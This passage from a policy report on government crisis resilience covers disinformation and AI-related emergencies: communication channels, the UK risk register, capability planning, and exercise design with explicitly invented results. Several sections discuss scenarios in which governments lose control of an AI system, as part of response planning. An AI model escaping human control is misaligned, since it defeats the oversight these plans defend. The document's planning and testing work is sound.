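The financial scenario shows how a true statement can make matters worse. Hostile states spread doubts about British banks, and small but real thefts from accounts then look like evidence of a cover-up. People rush to withdraw money, the banking systems buckle, and when the Treasury supports one bank, the public takes it as proof of collapse. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in 2019, when false rumours on WhatsApp prompted customers to take money out of Metro Bank, which was solvent, after its share price had fallen. A crisis body in this position would need to explain a rescue before rumours about it spread.

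The experts mapped who influenced whom in each scenario, then tested where an intervention might help. They found no single solution. *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026) reports seven areas that appeared most promising. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) lists them as local news, media literacy, proof of where content comes from, cyber security, AI risk management, crisis protocols for online platforms, and government planning that covers information failures as well as physical ones.

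These recommendations rest on expert judgement about invented events. Seger says similar methods anticipated dynamics resembling the Southport riots, which gives the scenarios some support but does not show that the remedies would work. The platform protocols and the planning are probably the most immediately useful to an emergency body, since it can agree both before a crisis. Rebuilding local news or teaching millions of people to assess sources would take years.

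### Four ways to reach the public

The Hawaii alert and the Zelensky video are useful tests of the methods below because the alert was a mistake sent over a genuine channel and the video was a forgery. The methods deal with these two cases very differently.

| Method | False alert from the real agency | Faked video of a leader | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed content labels | No protection, since the label would be valid | Useful if viewers expect a label and look for it | Reports that clear labels help users judge content |
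| Fixed announcement times | A known moment for a correction, though often too late | A known moment for a denial | Indirect, from the harm that silence did at Southport |
| Several broadcasters with one text | Spreads the mistake, then the correction | Exposes a fake that appears on only one channel | Hawaii shows the speed but not the effect on trust |
| Local officials in person | Too slow for the first hour | Can persuade people who distrust the government | Expert judgement and low public trust in government |

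Signed labels record how and when someone created or changed a piece of content, and a cryptographic signature protects the record. Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI support a common standard called C2PA, according to The Loop's *Digital resilience in the age of synthetic media*. According to the article, labels show where content came from, not whether it is true, and need rules on liability and auditing alongside them. Until labels are common, a missing label proves little. Suppose a government signs every video but 40% of the copies lose the label as people record their screens and forward the result. A viewer who rejects everything unlabelled would reject 40% of the genuine copies.

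Fixed announcement times give people a reason to wait before acting on a rumour, provided the government speaks at each one even when it has nothing new. They cannot replace an immediate correction. If Hawaii had relied on hourly bulletins, the first after the false 8:07 alert would have come at 9:00, 53 minutes later, whereas the actual correction took 38 minutes. An attacker also knows the timetable and can release a fake just before a bulletin.

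When several broadcasters read out the same text word for word, an altered version is easy to notice, and a hacker has to break into all of them to replace the text. But like data feeds that share a source, the broadcasters can all agree and still be wrong. They could check a message by calling a listed number before reading out anything that can wait five minutes. They also need corrections as quickly as alerts, and McGinnis expected the FCC to recommend that agencies notify the media of false alerts.

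Local officials and community leaders matter most where people do not believe the government. Only 43% of Britons consider the government trustworthy, according to Seger. CETaS researchers concluded after Southport that official denials needed support from other sources, such as community leaders and local councillors (Milmo and Halliday, 2025, in *Community leaders 'can help debunk false claims' after attacks*). AI also cannot imitate a councillor whom residents know and who speaks to them in person.

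Speaking to residents in person is slow. If 60 officials each hold two meetings a day for 100 people, they reach 12,000 people a day and would need 50 days to reach a city of 600,000. The emergency body should therefore send them first to places where a rumour is most likely to lead to violence or keep people from safety. They will need a printed text if the networks are down, and a number to ring when residents ask something the text does not answer.

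## Do exercises show that these arrangements work?

Printed cards, fallback channels and quorum rules help only if busy people use them correctly in an emergency. Exercises can show beforehand whether they would. So far there is little public evidence that a small group of leaders could keep making valid decisions after an AI incident had damaged both their information and their communication channels.

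### What governments had prepared by December 2026

On 14 July 2026 the UK government published the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), a new edition of its list of serious risks and the public version of a classified assessment. It covers 87 risks (UK government, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*, 2026). A new one, "digital resilience failure", builds on lessons from the CrowdStrike IT outage of July 2024. Such a failure could stop communications, broadcasting, emergency services and smartphones, so a crisis body would have to manage the emergency without its usual tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the government's estimates range from 1% to more than 25% for likelihood and from moderate to catastrophic for impact. Such wide ranges justify some preparation but are little help in deciding how much.

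The government classes AI as a chronic risk, like climate change, rather than a sudden emergency, and assesses it by a separate method. The officials responsible for each sudden risk must still show how AI could make it worse. In February 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. In his answer, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Dan Jarvis made no commitment but said the science department's own AI risk register included such scenarios.

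In 2026, British officials checked whether the state could respond to its listed risks by assessing 23 response capabilities against worst-case scenarios. For the first time, a red team (people assigned to find weaknesses) challenged the results. The findings are internal. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (2026) also describes an upgrade to the government's Resilient Voice System, which covers 47 sites, with five more expected by the end of the financial year. The system's value as a fallback depends on how much equipment it shares with the public telephone network.

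On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes its task as unlocking AI's opportunities while managing the technology safely. That is a policy role, and the announcement gave the committee no role in emergencies, so COBR would presumably still run the response to one. Ministers should decide in advance whether the committee or COBR may order a developer to suspend a model. A UK Parliament inquiry into the National Security Strategy had already found "a distinct lack of clarity" over which departments are responsible for which aspects of national security.

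Britain plans to hold its largest home defence exercise in decades in 2027. IBTimes UK's *UK Warns AI Could Target Water Supplies and Police Systems* reported that the exercise, Operation Albiston Shadow, will last several days, involve ministers and hundreds of officials, and run alongside a NATO exercise called CMX27. Manx Radio's *UK will run the biggest home defence exercise in decades next year* reported that the government had not specified the threats, while Asian Trader reported that the minister Darren Jones had told Parliament they would include cyberattacks, sabotage and disinformation. The exercise will test COBR much better if the planners also cut ministers' own communications.

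In the United States and the European Union, much of the published activity concerns reporting incidents rather than responding to them. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) list reporting duties in the EU's AI Act, a California law that took effect in January 2026 and a New York law that takes effect in January 2027. They object that each law assumes the government can trace, contain and repair whatever a company reports. They also cite the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan as an example of a government updating its incident-response plans. EU leaders discussed AI at a summit for the first time in November 2026, in Dublin. According to Antena 3's *Inteligența Artificială ar putea provoca apocalipsa*, citing Politico, they soon returned to Ukraine.

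*When digital systems fail*, an expert report for the UN's disaster risk office (UNDRR), describes a wider gap. Its experts consider a large, escalating failure of critical digital systems plausible, and think nobody has yet designed a framework for managing one.

### When twelve things have to work

Mengesha and colleagues also tried to work out what a government must be able to do in an AI crisis. Because experts disagree so widely about AI, the researchers did not rank threats by likelihood. They considered four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological attacks and AI-enabled cyberattacks. For each class they chose three features, each with two possible values, such as whether someone intends the harm, and looked for a severe scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. This spreads the scenarios more evenly than in an earlier American list, where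 12 of 15 concerned terrorism.

The researchers defined a capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing an AI model's deployment, and listed 65. For each scenario, a rater asks whether the situation calls for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater then scores how much the capability would help and how much damage using it would do. The 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios make 1,820 combinations, but the team had time to rate only 13 capabilities, each at most twice.

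In loss-of-control scenarios, up to 12 of those 13 capabilities were indispensable, so a government missing any one of them would fail. The gap between what a crisis required and what a government could improvise was also widest for loss of control, at 62%, compared with 36% for cyberattacks. The researchers warn that these numbers are illustrative, because they did the rating themselves instead of asking a large panel of experts, and their ratings for actions no state has ever taken are informed guesses.

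A calculation shows why the finding would matter if it held up. Suppose each of 12 indispensable capabilities works 95% of the time, independently of the others. All 12 will work at once only about 54% of the time. If all 12 also depend on one email system, a single fault there stops the whole response, however good each capability is.

None of the three features that define the scenarios concerns communications. Raters did ask whether an action could reach its target at each stage of a crisis, so a broken network could lower some ratings. Adding working or degraded communications as a fourth feature would show the effect directly, but it would double the number of scenarios in each class from eight to 16.

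Other planners have studied single threats in more depth. RAND, an American research organisation, published an outline for loss-of-control response planning in October 2025, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published work on AI security incidents in September 2025. Mengesha and colleagues say that each covers only one class of threat. A government adopting any such plan should check whether it assumes, without saying so, that communications will work. Staff can mark every step that needs a message to arrive, such as warning a developer or calling in an expert, and write down what happens if the message does not arrive.

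The study's cheapest recommendations are to name a lead institution for each kind of crisis and to check which contacts the government already has with AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators. Chatham House found that governments built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19, instead of beforehand.

### Two exercises from 2026

Cyber Coalition, NATO's largest cyber defence exercise, brought together about 1,800 soldiers and civilians from 29 member states and five partner countries for seven days. The Irish Times (2026) followed the Irish team of more than 90, which included staff from the health service and 18 from the electricity company ESB. In earlier years teams had defended an imaginary ally, but in 2026 each defended a digital copy of its own country. NATO hackers tried to steal classified data, cripple the power grid and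 disrupt satellite links, while the teams also faced a steady stream of alarming headlines and misinformation.

One of Ireland's two teams lost its simulated grid for 10 to 15 minutes and the other kept its grid running, according to a member of the Irish contingent. These results measure how well technicians defended a network, not whether ministers who had lost email could have assembled a quorum or recognised a forged order. Most participants also joined remotely from their home countries, so the exercise itself relied on working connections.

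Planners wrote the main storylines and used no AI in the exercise because of security and ethical concerns, so the teams did not face the change that worries NATO officials most. One of those officials, Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, said attackers might soon need only hours or even minutes to exploit a newly found weakness. Adding people would not fix this. The British Army's week-long exercise Defence Cyber Marvel was due to bring together more than 2,500 people in 36 teams, according to the UK government's *UK to lead multinational cyber defence exercise from Singapore* (2026), but it was also for cyber defence.

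The Chatham House simulation of November 2026 was closer to a crisis cabinet. Leo Varadkar, a former Irish prime minister, played the British prime minister in a disaster involving AI or a cyberattack. The Irish Times reports that figures from different sectors discussed what to decide, what to ask and what to tell the public. Until Chatham House publishes its planned full report, outsiders cannot know whether the organisers cut any communication channels or planted false information. A discussion like this is good for exposing disagreements about policy, but it can't show whether equipment such as a minister's satellite phone will work.

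### A test with the channels cut

A more demanding test could use the nine-member committee described earlier, with a quorum of six and members at two sites. Members would know that a test was coming within the month but not the day. A control team outside the secretariat would then:

- cut email and video for everyone, and mobile phones for three members, without notice
- feed believable but false figures into one data source
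- have an impostor with a cloned voice, and no code card, try to join as an absent member who has agreed to this
- mix ten forged orders with 40 genuine ones sent to operators' duty desks
- restore the links after four hours and allow one hour for the two sites to merge their records

The control team needs exact definitions before the exercise starts. The time to regain a quorum runs from the cut until six real members can take part in the same decision. A false order counts as accepted if a recipient acts on it. A true order counts as refused if the recipient rejects it or does nothing within 15 minutes. A decision is unreconciled if, at the end of the final hour, it is missing from one site's record or contradicts another that still stands. Observers should also time how long the committee takes to question the false figures.

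The test must not cause an emergency, as test data did at NORAD and a drill did in Hawaii. Every test order can tell the recipient to do something harmless, such as writing a number in a log. The false figures go to a separate copy of the display. Members have a phrase that stops the test at once if something real happens, and the control team keeps a working line to each of them.

### Reading the results

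The figures below are invented. They describe three runs of the test, with stricter identity checks in the last.

| Measure | March, date announced | June, no notice | October, no notice, stricter checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until members believed they had a quorum | 14 minutes | 31 minutes | 41 minutes |
| Time until they really had one | 14 minutes | 96 minutes | 41 minutes |
| False orders accepted | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
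| True orders refused | 1 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 9 of 40 |
| Decisions left unreconciled | 0 of 6 | 2 of 7 | 0 of 1 |

In June the committee counted the impostor as its sixth member, so everything it decided between the 31st and the 96th minute lacked a quorum, though nobody taking part knew it. If five real members were logged as back within 22 minutes, the long wait was for one person. Lowering the quorum to five would have saved 74 minutes but given up the protection against false members that a quorum of six provides. It would be better to find out first why that person took so long.

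The perfect score on false orders in March is only weak evidence that operators rarely accept forgeries. A committee whose operators accept one forgery in ten would reject ten in a row about 35% of the time. To be 95% confident that the acceptance rate is below 5%, the control team would need to see operators reject 59 forgeries in a row. October's improvement over June is more convincing. If the operators had still been accepting 30% of forgeries, they would have rejected all ten only about 3% of the time.

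The stricter checks also seem to have blocked more genuine orders, nine compared with four, though the increase could be partly chance. Taking the figures at face value, the change was worthwhile in the exercise if accepting a forgery was more than about 1.7 times as bad as refusing a genuine order. Forgeries would be rarer on an ordinary day, so the committee might keep the October checks for its most dangerous orders and go back to the June checks for the rest.

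October's last figure is weak evidence of success because the committee made only one decision, and a committee that makes few decisions has few to reconcile. The control team should therefore list beforehand the decisions that the scenario calls for and count how many the committee never made.

### Scripts, stand-ins and secrecy

People who know they are in an exercise expect tricks, so they probably catch more fakes than they normally would. Exercises also test only the faults their planners thought of. On 11 September 2001, the conference calls connected but did not include everyone who needed to be on them. An exercise planner would probably have included the right people and missed the problem.

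This makes a pass less informative than a failure. A committee that struggles in a drill it was warned about, with a planned end time and no real casualties, would very likely struggle in an emergency. Scripted drills can also find simple faults even if the scenario is unrealistic, as the MITRE exercise did with out-of-date contact lists. To reduce the effect of expectation, the control team can send a single forged order during a normal week. The secretariat can also learn from real outages. After the Microsoft failure of November 2026, for example, it could have asked each member when they noticed, which channel they tried next and how soon someone could have reached them.

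Leaders often send deputies to exercises because they are busy. This is partly realistic, since ministers also send deputies to COBR, and a deputy may well answer the telephone at 3 a.m. But a deputy's good performance does not show that the minister knows where to find their own code card. The Chatham House simulation could not have tested this, because an actor played the prime minister. The Cabinet Office says that its crisis management programme has trained ministers and more than 4,500 civil servants since 2023, including over 155 of the most senior. Training is useful, but it doesn't show whether they can do the job without their usual tools.

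A secretariat could ask members to do only a 15-minute contact and identity drill, which is hard to refuse, and have their deputies take part in the longer exercise. Results should record who attended in person. If the finance minister has a veto and has missed every drill, that is the committee's most important gap, and its average time to reconnect won't show it.

Secrecy is the hardest objection for outsiders judging these exercises to answer, because published results could show an attacker which channel fails first. Britain has not published its capabilities assessment. Early findings from Exercise PEGASUS, which the Cabinet Office calls the largest national pandemic exercise in British history, informed a strategy in March 2026, but the exercise's own report was not due until the winter. Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy has told the government to avoid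 being "unduly opaque" and asked for annual progress updates.

Governments can publish more than they usually do without helping attackers. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a government witness said that the first two years of GovAssure, which checks departments' cyber security, found widespread low maturity in basic controls, including response planning, but did not name the weak departments. Mengesha and colleagues argue more broadly that an adversary could work out such gaps anyway. That is plausible for gaps such as missing legal powers, but much less so for details such as the battery life of a satellite phone.

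The Cabinet Office plans to have independent panels of outside experts examine preparations for the most serious emergencies, and it ran a pilot in December 2025. Such a panel could see everything, including the radio frequencies and the names of members who failed an identity check. The public could see the pass mark for each measure, whether the committee met it, and how many faults from the previous exercise were still unfixed.
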